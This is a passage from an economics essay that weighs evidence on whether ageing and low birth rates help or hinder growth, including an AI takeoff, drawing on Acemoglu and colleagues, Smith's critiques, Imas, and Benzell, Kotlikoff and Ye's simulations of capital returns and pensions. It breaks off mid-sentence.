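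Demographics alone do not explain recent American data on business creation. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that Americans have been forming businesses much faster since 2021 than before the pandemic, and that projections of new employers have risen further since early 2025. The projections suggest that other forces can outweigh slow workforce growth, though they cover one country and are not counts of firms that hired someone.

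AI might be one such force. In these models, new firms form because there are more workers to organise. AI systems that could do whole jobs would add to the labour supply much as a growing workforce does, and could raise the startup rate in an ageing country. None of the four models includes AI, so this is only an inference from how they work.

### Older firms and older workers

A decline in startups would matter more if old firms were slow to adopt AI, and there is some evidence that they are. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, and that the share was lower among older firms and firms with older directors. But larger firms used AI more, and old firms tend to be large. An economy dominated by old firms might therefore use AI almost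 as widely as one with many startups.

Older workers also use AI less. Henseke analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 working people in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, ranging from under 3% to about 25% by country. He reports that studies of individual workers consistently find less use at older ages, as earlier studies did with computers and the internet. In South Korea, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that use peaks among workers in their 20s and 30s and then falls steadily with age. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of government employees in several countries, finds much larger differences by age than by gender. Its respondents came from an online panel, whose members probably use AI more than most people do.

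Differences between jobs and employers can be just as important. In the public-sector survey, 93% of people in technology and digital services used AI, compared with 53% in social welfare and housing. Henseke finds that workers whose jobs suit AI are more likely to use it in countries where more people work with computers and employers provide more training. He also cites research by Bick and co-authors, who found that encouragement from employers was the main reason Americans used AI more than Europeans. Age may still help explain differences between countries, since he cites a study by Liu and Wang that linked the use of generative AI to the share of young people in the population. But use is very high in South Korea, one of the fastest-ageing countries in the world, where 51.8% of workers use generative AI for work.

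Ageing alone would have little effect on the share of workers who use AI. Suppose 60% of workers under 45 use it and 35% of older workers do. If ageing moved 10% of all workers from the younger group to the older one, total use would fall by 2.5 percentage points. In Gallup surveys, the share of American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 (Fortune, 2026) to half in February 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, 2026). At that pace, use grows by 2.5 points in about three months, whereas a ten-point shift in the workforce's age mix usually takes many years.

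The age gap in AI use may also narrow by itself. Surveys taken at one time cannot show whether older people use AI less because of their age or because they learned to work without it. If the second reason matters more, today's young users will keep using AI as they age. Part of the gap may come from employers. In a 2024 survey by Generation, an employment charity, 90% of American hiring managers said they were likely to consider candidates under 35 for jobs that involve AI, but only 32% said the same of candidates over 60.

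An older workforce may be more of an obstacle when firms reorganise work around AI than when they first start using it. Most firms have not yet reorganised. About nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives who used AI themselves did so for about an hour and a half a week on average. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. No survey here measures whether firms with older workforces reorganise more slowly, which is the part of the argument that matters most for a takeoff. If AI replaces workers completely, their willingness to use it no longer matters, though managers still have to decide to make the change.

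### Whether AI itself could reduce demand

The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), asks who would buy the extra output if AI took most people's wages. In his model, firms produce only what people will buy. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, while the owners of capital, who already have most of what they want, spend 20 cents. Total output is then

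output = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Suppose that before AI, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of each extra dollar they get, while the people who receive the other 40% spend 20%. Overall, people spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, of each extra dollar. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/0.38, or 100. If AI then cuts workers' share to 5% and lower prices raise baseline spending to 40, people spend only 23.5% of each extra dollar. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

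This simple version leaves out investment. If owners invested the money they did not spend, they would buy machines instead of consumer goods, and output need not fall. Imas calculates that this would require investment to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%, which he considers unrealistic unless profitable projects became much more common. But models of explosive growth assume that they would. If AI workers were as cheap as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, owners would have a strong reason to build more of them. Demand would therefore collapse only if AI were good enough to eliminate nearly all wages and yet left its owners with too few profitable uses for their savings.

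Imas himself thinks the economy is unlikely to shrink. Wages would probably fall more gradually and by less, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would respond before output fell that far. But he expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

Ageing could soften the effect, since retired people spend money without earning wages. Suppose retired people received half of all capital income and spent 80 cents of each extra dollar, while other owners still spent 20 cents. With baseline spending adjusted so that output again starts at 100, AI would reduce output by 43% instead of 48%. If all owners spent 80 cents, the fall would be 24%. Retired people who own shares through pension funds are already an example of the widely shared ownership that Imas recommends. State pensions funded by wage taxes would give much less protection, because that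 revenue would fall along with wages.

Ageing could worsen a second danger, which is that technology reduces the saving that funds investment. Imas also describes *Robots Are Us*, an earlier model by Benzell and co-authors in which young people save from their wages and old people spend their savings. Software lasts longer as technology improves, so programmers compete with a growing stock of old code and their wages fall. The young then save less, which leaves less money to invest in machines. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and later falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

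An older population has more people spending their savings and fewer young people saving. In Imas's first model this supports demand, but in *Robots Are Us* it could leave less money to invest in machines, unless older people keep their wealth or foreigners supply the capital.

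## Whether low birth rates have slowed growth since 1950

A shortage of young workers may push firms to automate, while smaller markets and older firms may hold them back. Annual births per 100 people worldwide fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, so economists can check which effect has been stronger so far. The decline began much earlier in some countries than in others.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, compared countries with different birth rates to test whether low birth rates hold back growth. They found that countries with lower birth rates later had higher output per working-age adult and about the same total output. Critics doubt that low birth rates were the cause, and several studies of ageing find the opposite.

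### How the test works

Acemoglu and colleagues compare a country's growth with its birth rate 20 years before that growth began, because people born then were just reaching working age. In simplified form, their equation is

growth over the period = constant + β × earlier birth rate + controls

Here β is the extra growth associated with a birth rate one point higher. The controls are initial output per working-age adult (anyone aged 20 to 70) and the numbers of people aged 20 to 45 and 45 to 70.

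They use birth rates because economic growth can cause population growth. Prosperity attracts migrants and lengthens lives, but it cannot change how many people were born 20 years earlier. Parents may have more children when they expect the economy to do well. The method allows for this, as long as parents know no more about the future than can be predicted from income and population data.

Economists usually report such results in log points. A difference of 23 log points means one country has e^0.23 ≈ 1.26 times as much as another, or 26% more. Small differences are almost the same in log points and in percentages.

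Across 107 countries, a birth rate one point lower in 1950 (say, 2 births per 100 people instead of 3) was associated with 23 log points more output per working-age adult in 2020, or about 0.46 percentage points of extra growth a year. The American birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 points below Mexico's, which by this estimate explains about three quarters of the gap in growth between the two countries from 1970 to 2020.

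The timing also fits, because birth rates had no visible relationship with growth until the children reached working age. The gap then widened to 22 log points (25%) after 20 years and 29 log points (34%) after 40.

The second comparison covers 722 American commuting zones, which are areas where most residents both live and work. It uses weekly wages, adjusted for changes in the mix of ages, sexes, races and education levels. Where the 1940 birth rate was one point lower, wages grew 15 log points (16%) more between 1960 and 2020. The effect is smaller than between countries, partly because local birth rates tend to converge, so a low rate reduces a commuting zone's workforce by less than half as much as a country's.

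### Whether technology made up for the missing workers

In both comparisons, total GDP or earnings did not change significantly, so something must have made up for the missing workers. Thirty years after the first small generation starts work, a birth rate one point lower leaves the working-age population about 16 log points (15%) smaller. Workers receive about 60% of national income, so this loss alone would lower output by 0.6 × 16, or 9.6 log points. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that TFP was 15 log points higher by then, more than enough to offset this loss.

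Their explanation is that firms automated more because young workers were scarce. In their model, the effect on total output depends on two quantities. One is displacement, the percentage by which 1% more automation lowers the output that an extra young worker adds. The other is saturation, the percentage by which 1% more automation lowers the gain from automating further. If the number of young workers falls by 1%, total output changes by

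−(their share of income) × (1 − displacement / saturation) percent

With a share of 0.6, output falls by 0.6% if there is no displacement, does not change if displacement equals saturation, and rises by 0.3% if displacement is one and a half times as large as saturation. Unchanged output therefore implies that displacement and saturation have been about equal. Firms automate a lot in response to scarcity when machines are close substitutes for workers and the gains from further automation fade slowly.

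The TFP estimate alone does not confirm this explanation, because better government or anything else that helped countries with low birth rates would also have raised TFP.

Patents are more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. In countries with a birth rate one point lower, the share of patents in computing and information technology rose by 10 percentage points more over 20 years, with a standard error of 4. The share of automation patents rose by 7 points more, but with a standard error of 9, so the true effect could be zero. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite Bergeaud and co-authors, who found that French regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later patented more labour-saving technology.

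The evidence gives little support to two other explanations. Smaller families might raise output by letting parents and schools spend more on each child, or by letting more women take jobs. But in the comparison between countries, lower birth rates went with smaller gains in schooling and in women's employment. In American commuting zones, the share of young adults with a college degree rose by about 2 percentage points, but this accounts for only about 1.5 of the 10 or more log points of extra wage growth.

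### Deaths in the Second World War

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older, so these comparisons cannot show which change matters. To separate the two, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths were mainly of young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population at all ages. The researchers compared both with GDP per person in 31 countries in 1985, controlling for GDP per person in 1935.

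For each 1% of its population that a country lost in military deaths, its GDP per person in 1985 was 9.1 log points (about 10%) higher. For each 1% lost in civilian deaths, it was 3.6 log points lower, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. Among the 18 countries with age data, the estimates were 4.5 log points higher for military deaths and 4.6 lower for civilian deaths. Military deaths, unlike civilian deaths, reduced the share of young adults in the population.

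With so few countries, the comparison cannot separate the loss of young men from everything else that came with heavy fighting, including destruction and reconstruction. The estimates are also suspiciously large. In Jones's model, a 1% smaller population eventually lowers income per person by about a third of 1%, roughly a tenth of the loss estimated for civilian deaths.

If the pattern is real, a scarcity of young people raises output per person, while a smaller population lowers it. A population that shrinks at a steady rate eventually stops ageing, so the gain would end, but the loss would continue as the population kept shrinking.

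### How much the results depend on the method

The table shows how the main estimates change when Acemoglu and colleagues add all their controls at once. For countries, the controls are schooling, the share of people in cities and world region. For commuting zones, they also include the shares of jobs in manufacturing and farming. Each figure is the gain associated with a birth rate one point lower.

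| Comparison | Basic controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Output per working-age adult, 107 countries, 1970–2020 | 26% (23 log points, standard error 11) | 4% (4 log points, standard error 12) |
| The same, over two 25-year periods | 25% (22, standard error 5) | 12% (11, standard error 6) |
| Wages, 722 commuting zones, 1960–2020, larger zones count for more | 16% (15, standard error 4) | 7% (7, standard error 2) |
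| The same, all zones count equally | 5% (5, standard error 1) | 3% (3, standard error 1) |

Smith objects that the estimate for countries keeps shrinking as controls are added. No study can control for every difference between countries, so if the included controls remove much of an effect, the missing ones might remove the rest. He points out that the paper does not control for institutions such as property rights and the rule of law, though Acemoglu has argued for much of his career that they are the main cause of development.

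Acemoglu and colleagues reply in the paper that using all the controls together leaves too little variation to identify the effect over 50 years. If that fully explained the result, the standard error should have grown a lot. It rose only from 11 to 12 while the estimate fell from 23 to 4, which fits Smith's interpretation better.

Other versions of the analysis support the paper's conclusion. Weighting countries by population gives an estimate over two 25-year periods of 34 log points with basic controls and 32 with all of them, but a few very large countries, above all China and India, then account for most of the weight. In a group of 45 countries with birth records back to 1930, the estimate is 42 log points with all the controls, about twice its standard error.

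Smith's second objection is that Acemoglu and colleagues report "no negative impact" on total GDP when they should say only that they could not find one. Their 50-year estimate has a standard error of 14 log points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 25% reduction in total GDP to a 29% increase when the birth rate is one point lower. The evidence that output per working-age adult did not suffer is much stronger.

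The American results are more robust to added controls, but Smith worries that they may reflect workers and firms moving between cities. If talented people left Gary, Indiana, for Boston after 1970, and biotech and software companies followed them, Boston's wages would have risen faster whatever its birth rate had been in 1940. Adjusting wages for education would not remove this effect, because a degree does not capture all of a person's skills. He also notes that the commuting zones with the most robots include Detroit and other industrial towns in the Midwest, not the coastal cities where wages grew fastest.

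The estimates fit his explanation at least as well as the authors'. The effect is three times as large when bigger zones get more weight, which fits the movement of talent and high-wage industries into big cities. It is also largest for the children born in 1970, who entered the workforce around 1990, when this concentration was well under way. However, a long-standing advantage of some cities would have produced a relationship between birth rates and wages even before each generation started work, and there was no significant relationship then.

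### Studies that find harm from ageing

In *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth*, Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) compared American states between 1980 and 2010. They used each state's earlier age structure to predict how fast it would age, so that later migration could not distort the result. When the share of people aged 60 or over rose by 10%, for example from 20% to 22% of the population, GDP per person fell by 5.5% relative to other states. A third of the loss came from slower employment growth and two thirds from slower growth in output per worker.

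By one estimate, ageing took a total of 0.3 percentage points a year off growth in GDP per person. According to NBER's *Population Aging and Economic Growth* (2016), the share of Americans aged 60 or over will rise by 40% between 2010 and 2050. If that rise has the same proportional effect as past ageing, GDP per person would be about 17% lower in 2050 than it would have been without ageing.

Acemoglu and colleagues reran this study and argue that its result is fragile. The original analysis controlled for each state's mix of industries in each decade. Without those controls, the estimated loss from a 10% rise in the older share drops from 5.5% to 0.3%. With the controls but without Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC, it is 3.5%, and the margin of error includes zero. Without the controls or those three places, the estimate becomes a small gain.

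These checks weaken the finding but do not refute it. Controlling for industry is reasonable because a state with declining industries may also age quickly as young people leave, though 153 observations is a small sample for such controls. The same controls reduce Acemoglu and colleagues' wage estimate for two 30-year periods from 11 log points to 7, and adding all their other controls reduces it to 3.

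The two studies could both be right, because they also measure different things. Maestas and colleagues divide GDP by everyone, including retired people, while Acemoglu and colleagues divide it by adults aged 20 to 70. Under the euro-area projection that Weil cites, output per working-age adult would have to rise by 16% between 2019 and 2050 to keep output per adult at its 2019 level. Smith thinks GDP per person is the measure that matters, and that output per hour would describe productivity better than output per working-age adult.

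Hayashi (2025) compared countries instead of states. His main result comes from 52 countries that already had high life expectancy and low fertility by 1990. He compared each country's ratio of people aged 50 to 79 to people aged 20 to 49 with its growth in GDP per person from 1990 to 2020. He estimates that a 10% higher ratio was associated with growth about 0.36 percentage points lower each year, mostly because TFP grew more slowly. The association was much weaker in the full sample of countries. Smith interprets this as a sign that falling fertility helps countries still above the replacement rate and harms those already below it.

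Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the calculation and got nearly the same figures. When they compared growth with the change in the age ratio instead of its level, the estimate was no longer negative. It was slightly positive but not statistically significant for the same 52 countries, and positive and significant for all countries.

This disagreement is about theory as much as statistics. Hayashi assumes that younger workers do much of the research, so a country should grow slowly for as long as it has few of them. Testing this requires comparing growth with the level of the age ratio, as he did. Acemoglu and colleagues think young people are more likely to do manual work that machines can take over. In their theory, a change in the age ratio moves income to a new level but does not keep growth slower afterwards. Their test suits that theory, but its result does not show that Hayashi's is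 wrong.

According to Smith, Aksoy and co-authors also found that low fertility and slow population growth were associated with slower economic growth in OECD countries from 1970 to 2014. Acemoglu and colleagues did not rerun this study, but they say that studies finding harm to growth usually cover shorter periods than their own and do not focus on differences in birth rates.

Some earlier studies also found no sign that ageing or low birth rates slowed growth. In 2017, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries over the years 1990 to 2015 and found no negative relationship between ageing and growth after accounting for how rich each country was at the start, according to Equitable Growth's *Demographics, robots, and global economic growth*. In China, Li and Zhang found that provinces with a larger share of Han Chinese, the group to which the one-child policy applied, grew faster between 1978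 and 1998, though their study covers only 28 provinces.

In *No evidence ageing or declining populations compromise socio-economic performance of countries*, Bradshaw and McDermott (2025) find that countries with slow or negative population growth do better on average on each of nine indicators, including wealth, patents, research spending and healthy life expectancy. This is weak evidence about how population growth affects these outcomes, because people have fewer children as countries become richer and better educated.

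Together, these studies make it unlikely that low birth rates have so far caused a large fall in output per working-age adult. They do not show that low birth rates raised it by as much as 26%, or settle whether ageing has lowered output per person.

### Fertility below the range of the data

Fernández-Villaverde argues that even a sound result about the past would be little help in predicting what is coming. In a passage that Smith quotes, he compares a fertility rate of 1.56, close to the current American rate, with one of 0.75, close to South Korea's. Economists would call both low, but after a century the first leaves about 40% of the population and the second about 3.5%. Nothing in seven decades of data resembles the second case.

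Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree with Fernández-Villaverde, writing that the changes ahead, particularly in China, are outside the range of the historical evidence. Acemoglu (2026) notes in a Time essay, *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World*, that China's old-age dependency ratio will rise from 21% to almost 34% by 2035. Their result did hold when they tested it in the countries that already had low fertility by 1990, with an estimate of 21 log points. But the birth rates in that test date from 1950 and 1975, so it doesn't answer Fernández-Villaverde's objection.

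At such low birth rates, the predicted effect depends heavily on the form of the equation. South Korea now has 0.46 births a year per 100 people, so its rate cannot fall by another full point. If a country's rate halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the main equation, which uses the fall of 0.4 points, predicts a gain in output per working-age adult of about 9 log points. A second version, which uses proportional changes in birth rates, predicts about 35. The authors describe their results as robust to this change, but the second version's 50-year estimate is not statistically different from zero with the basic controls and changes sign with all the controls. The historical data therefore give no reliable estimate of the effect of halving a very low birth rate.

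The comparisons also cannot test the most important claim on the other side, which is that fewer people produce fewer ideas. Acemoglu and colleagues write that their findings are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. But in Jones's model, growth in every country depends on the number of researchers worldwide, so if that number fell, growth would slow everywhere at once. The slowdown would appear in the equation's constant, which is the same for all countries in a period, and not in β.

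Countries with low birth rates were also growing in a world that had plenty of new researchers. World population roughly doubled between 1960 and 2000. South Korea could have fewer children and still use chips, medicines and machine tools that foreigners had invented. Once the world's population shrinks, no country will have that advantage. The past seventy years contain no example of how growth responds to a shrinking world population.

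### What the past implies for growth with AI

The historical effect of lower birth rates is small compared with explosive growth. Acemoglu and colleagues' estimates over 40 and 50 years imply that a birth rate one point lower adds about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in output per working-age adult. Giving larger countries more weight raises the estimate to about 1.4 points a year, but a takeoff would add more than 25 points. A shortage of workers has at most helped economies keep up their usual pace of growth, so nothing in this record suggests that it could start a takeoff by itself.

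The record since 1950 matters more for the years before a takeoff, when the economy still has to pay for research, chips and power stations. If total output holds up as the workforce shrinks, ageing countries can keep funding those investments. It is reasonable to expect output to hold up, but the wide margin of error on total GDP means this is not established.

Smith sees a contradiction between this optimism and what Acemoglu has written about AI. In 2024 Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise TFP by less than 0.53% in total over ten years. In 2021 he warned that AI, if it stayed on its current path, could push down wages without raising productivity much. Smith argues that if automation has such weak effects, it cannot make up for the missing workers, and ageing is more dangerous than it used to be.

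If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year and workers receive 60% of income, output falls by about 0.6% a year, or 6% in a decade, unless something offsets it. A gain of 0.53% over that decade would cover less than a tenth of the loss. Offsetting the rest would require other technology, such as industrial robots, or extra investment.

The two positions are compatible if AI is only a small part of the technology that replaces workers. The forecast also covers AI's effect at only one point in its development, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, which would offset about three quarters of the loss from a workforce shrinking by 1% a year. If they are right, the old pattern could continue, with AI as the main labour-saving technology.

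Smith's point about wages is weaker. He notes that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2017 that robots lower wages, while the new paper links automation with higher ones. But the automation has a different cause in each case. Robots adopted because they have become cheaper compete with existing workers. When firms buy robots because workers are scarce, the scarcity has already raised wages, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model the robots reverse only part of that rise. AI that improves quickly for reasons unrelated to a shortage of workers is closer to the first case. An ageing country could then have rising output and falling wages together, and growth since 1950 gives little guidance about that outcome.

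## Whether ageing makes capital for AI cheaper or scarcer

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, explosive growth requires people to save and invest about a fifth of output, and more if AI workers turn out to be expensive. Ageing changes how much people save and how many workers need machines. Most models of ageing predict that capital becomes cheaper, but pension costs tend to make it more expensive.

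### Saving over a lifetime

In the life-cycle theory of saving, people build up wealth while they work and spend it in retirement. Suppose everyone works for 40 years, is retired for 20, spends the same amount every year and earns no interest. Each person then saves a third of their earnings, and in a population of constant size, wealth per worker is ten years' earnings. If people live five years longer but retire at the same age, they save 38% of their earnings, and wealth per worker rises to 12.5 years' earnings. If people have the original lifespan but the population shrinks by 1% a year, older people make up more of it, and wealth per worker is 11.4 years' earnings.

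An old population owns a lot of wealth but adds little to it, because retired people spend what workers save. The extra wealth builds up only while the population is ageing, and much of it is houses and other assets that nobody can turn into data centres.

More wealth per worker lowers the return on each dollar of capital. Leaving out taxes,

return = capital's share of income × output / capital − depreciation

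Benzell and colleagues simulate a rise in the United States' capital stock from three years' output in 2017 to 5.8 years' output in 2100. If owners of capital receive 34% of income and 5% of capital wears out each year, the return on capital falls from 6.3% (34% ÷ 3 − 5%) to 0.9%.

Retired people spend less of their wealth than the theory implies. *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) uses American survey data from 2016 in which wealth rises steeply during working life and falls only a little in old age, partly because people keep money for medical bills and their heirs. This strengthens the effect of ageing on demand for assets. In a model of Japan in *Aging interest rates inflation and output* (2025), ageing also raises demand for assets and lowers real interest rates (interest rates after inflation).

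However, *Asset Demand and Real Interest Rates* attributes much of the growth in American demand for assets in the 30 years before Covid to people wanting more wealth at a given age and income, rather than to ageing. Among those aged 55 to 64, wealth rose by 45 to 55% relative to income.

Cheaper capital would help the long-lived parts of an AI build-out, such as power stations, more than short-lived parts such as chips. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it loses value. If chips lose 25% of their value a year, a fall in the interest rate from 6% to 2% cuts their yearly cost from 31% of the price to 27%, a saving of 13%. For a power station that loses 4% of its value a year, the same fall cuts the yearly cost from 10% of the price to 6%, a saving of 40%.

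### Secular stagnation

Secular stagnation is a lasting shortage of demand that arises when people want to save more than firms want to invest. The American economist Alvin Hansen proposed the idea in 1938, partly because population growth was slowing, and Lawrence Summers revived it in 2013. If nobody borrows the extra savings, that money goes unspent, so firms sell less and cut output. Incomes then fall until people can no longer afford to save so much.

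Lower interest rates normally prevent this by encouraging firms to borrow. But central banks cannot cut rates far below zero, because savers would switch to cash. With inflation at 2%, the real interest rate therefore cannot fall much below −2%.

Ageing could push economies towards that limit. In Benzell and colleagues' baseline, the return to capital falls to 1.6% by 2100. Government bonds pay less than capital because they are safer, and Auclert and colleagues' figures for 2024 imply a gap of about 3.4 percentage points. If the gap stayed the same, government bonds in 2100 would pay about −1.8% after inflation. This estimate is rough because it combines two models, but it shows that a positive return to capital does not rule out secular stagnation.

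AI investment could absorb the surplus of savings, and the extra borrowing to build data centres and power stations would push interest rates back up. Because of the surplus, an ageing world could finance more AI investment before rates became high enough to hold it back. But weak demand could discourage that investment, since firms build less when they expect smaller markets.

### Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye's simulation

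Benzell and colleagues model 17 regions covering 99% of the world's people. Households save for retirement, can live to 100, and leave money to their heirs only because they do not know when they will die. Capital moves freely between regions. Each year, every region chooses between the technology it used in 2017 and a frontier technology that gives machines and highly skilled workers a larger role.

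In the baseline, the frontier technology raises capital's share of American income from 34% in 2017 to 37% in 2050. In a scenario called transformative AI, the share reaches 60%. The researchers ran the model with the UN's population projections from 2017 and again with those from 2024, keeping everything else the same. The 2024 projections put the world's population in 2100 at 9.7 billion, down from 10.4 billion in the older ones, and China accounts for more than half of the difference.

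The return to capital is 5.9% in 2017. The table shows what happens to it later.

| Population projection and technology | Return to capital, 2050 | Return to capital, 2100 | World output, 2100 (trillions of 2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN 2017, baseline | 3.1% | 1.9% | 852 |
| UN 2024, baseline | 2.8% | 1.6% | 768 |
| UN 2024 with low fertility, baseline | 2.6% | 0.8% | 520 |
| UN 2024, transformative AI | 7.4% | 6.1% | 942 |

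The newer UN projections lower the return on capital by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the fall comes from ageing that both sets of projections share and from high saving in China and other Asian countries. Lower fertility still leaves more capital to invest abroad. Under the newer projections, China's wealth in 2100 is a third smaller, but its smaller workforce uses 45% less capital. China therefore invests about $332 trillion abroad instead of $256 trillion. By 2100, foreigners own over half of the capital in the United States.

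Transformative AI removes the glut mainly by raising capital's share of income. In the formula above, capital worth 5.8 years of output earns a return of 5.3% when capital's share is 60%, compared with 0.9% when it is 34%. Saving also falls at first, because households expect to be richer later and spend more immediately.

That makes capital scarce in the early decades. In 2050, American output is 90% above the baseline, but world output is only 2% above it, because investment has moved there from other regions. China's output is 17% below the baseline and sub-Saharan Africa's is 20% below. By 2100, world output is 23% above the baseline, which more than offsets the effect of the lower population projections.

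Even this scenario is far from explosive growth. World output grows by about 3.1% a year to 2050, almost the same as in the baseline, and American output by 4.7%. Labour still earns 40% of income, and the researchers fix the growth of total factor productivity in advance, so AI cannot speed up research in the model. An AI takeoff with growth of 30% a year would need much more capital and could push returns on capital well above 7%.

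Holding TFP growth fixed also means that population does not affect how quickly new ideas arrive. Output per worker grows by 2.1% a year under both UN projections, whereas in Jones's model it would grow more slowly with fewer people. If new ideas arrived more slowly, firms would have fewer profitable investments, so capital would be even cheaper but less useful.

### Why some regions never adopt the technology

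Benzell and colleagues use Zeira's condition, under which machines are profitable only where labour is expensive enough. In their baseline, India, Brazil, Mexico, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and most of the rest of Latin America do not adopt the frontier technology this century. Wages in sub-Saharan Africa fall from an average of 8% of the American level in 2017 to about 5% in 2100.

The size of the loss from adopting too early follows from the production formula. Using French factory data, the researchers set the benefit of a one-point rise in capital's share at 0.3% of American output, with the same machines and workers. The benefit depends on the logarithm of capital per worker, so for a country with a tenth as much capital per worker it is

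0.3 − ln 10 = −2.0

Each point would therefore cost that country 2% of its output, unless the new technology attracted enough foreign capital to offset the loss. The loss grows as the frontier advances, so more advanced AI can delay adoption. China adopts in 2024 in the baseline, but under transformative AI it waits until its wages have risen enough, in 2042.

The change in population projections has little effect on these decisions. It brings China's adoption forward by four years in the baseline and two under transformative AI. Only two regions that would otherwise never adopt do so by 2100: Mexico and a group of Asian countries that includes Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam. Both adopt in the 2090s, and only with faster AI progress.

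Acemoglu and Restrepo found a much stronger link between ageing and robots, which they attribute to a shortage of middle-aged production workers. Benzell and colleagues group workers by skill, not age, and assume that capital moves freely, so a region with fewer workers attracts less capital and its wages hardly change. Their model leaves out the shortage of middle-aged workers, so its result does not contradict the evidence on robots.

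### Pension costs and taxes

Pensions can reverse the effect of ageing on saving. Most governments pay today's pensions out of today's taxes, so the required payroll tax rate is

average pension / average wage × retired people per worker

In the projection that Weil cites, the euro area's old-age dependency ratio rises from 35 retired people per 100 workers in 2019 to 57 in 2050. If the pension is worth 40% of the wage, funding it requires a 14% tax on wages at the 2019 ratio and 23% at the 2050 ratio. Higher taxes leave young workers with less money to save, and workers who expect a pension have less reason to save.

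Auclert and colleagues derive a rule for the second effect. When the interest rate equals the economy's growth rate, a more generous pension changes the wealth that people want to hold by roughly

extra pension spending × (average age of spending − average age of receiving a pension)

If people spend their money at an average age of 50 and receive pensions at an average age of 75, each extra $1 billion a year in pensions lowers the wealth they want to hold by $25 billion. One estimate is that the expansion of American Social Security since 1950 reduced the demand for assets by 71% of GDP and raised returns by about half a percentage point.

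In Benzell and colleagues' baseline, the average payroll tax rate worldwide rises from 13.1% in 2017 to 25.4% in 2100, with increases from 10.7% to 38.1% in China and from 13.6% to 28.2% in America. The return to capital still falls, which the researchers attribute to Asia's high saving rates.

Transformative AI makes governments richer but undermines pensions funded by payroll taxes. In 2100, total American taxes are 26% of income, compared with 47% in the baseline. But the payroll tax rate is 38% rather than 28%, because wages are a smaller part of the economy. If pensions cost 12% of national income, for example, they take 19% of wages when workers earn 63% of that income and 30% when workers earn 40%. Western Europe, and China before it adopts the technology, would need to tax wages at close to 100% unless they cut benefits.

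Benzell and colleagues conclude that governments would have to fund pensions from taxes on consumption or capital instead. The choice matters for a takeoff because a tax on capital would reduce investors' after-tax returns from building more AI, while a tax on consumption would encourage saving.

### AI and longer lives in one model

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) compares the two forces directly in a simpler model of one closed economy. In the model, AI is a separate kind of capital from ordinary machines and buildings, and families choose how many children to have. The table shows how far each outcome moves from its normal level after a temporary rise in AI productivity, and after an equally unusual rise in the chance of surviving into retirement.

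| | AI becomes more productive | People live longer |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | +0.08% | −0.2% |
| Return to AI capital | +0.43% | −0.11% |
| Wage | +0.03% | +0.14% |
| Output | +0.11% at once, then fades | +0.3% after four or five periods |
| Fertility | Slightly higher | −0.2% |

Better AI raises returns on capital by giving firms a reason to borrow, while longer lives lower them by giving households a reason to save. Both effects hold whatever preferences households have. The sizes of these effects in the model are a poor guide to a takeoff, in which AI would improve many times over and keep improving. The model also treats ageing as the result of longer lives, with lower fertility as a consequence, whereas falling births are the main cause of ageing in most countries.

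Whether AI raises wages depends on how easily it replaces people. Firms in the model produce

Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φA)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/ε

Here K is ordinary capital, H is hours of work, A is the stock of AI capital (in this formula only), φ is its productivity and α is ordinary capital's share of income, one third. The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is ε. If s is AI's share of the income that AI and workers earn between them, 1% more AI capital changes the wage by

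(1 − α) × s − ρ × s percent

The first term is the gain in output per worker, and the second is the loss from machines taking over work. Wages rise if ρ is below 1 − α, that is, if ε is below 1/α, or about 3. Yango sets ε at 2 and s at 0.21, so 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, while workers' share of income falls by 1%. With ε at 4 and the same s, the same increase in AI capital would lower the wage by about 0.2%.

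Yango considers a value above 3 implausible because most estimates lie between 0.4 and 1.3. But those estimates are for how easily capital in general replaces labour, and Yango notes that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Forecasts of explosive growth suppose AI that could do nearly everything people do, and the value for such AI would be well above 3.

The condition also holds ordinary capital constant. If ordinary capital grew at the same rate as output, wages would rise at any finite ε under the same formula. An ageing population could therefore help workers share in the gains from AI by keeping capital cheap.

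### Why Auclert and colleagues expect something different

Auclert and colleagues treat the interest rate as depending on how much wealth people want to hold relative to the supply of assets, which are mainly company capital, the value of future profits, and government debt. Assets in the United States were worth 637% of GDP in 2024. Their average return had fallen by about two percentage points since the 1950s, to 4.2%. Ageing and slower population growth pushed the return down by about 1.6 points, partly offset by forces such as rising profits.

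To forecast, they use the rule

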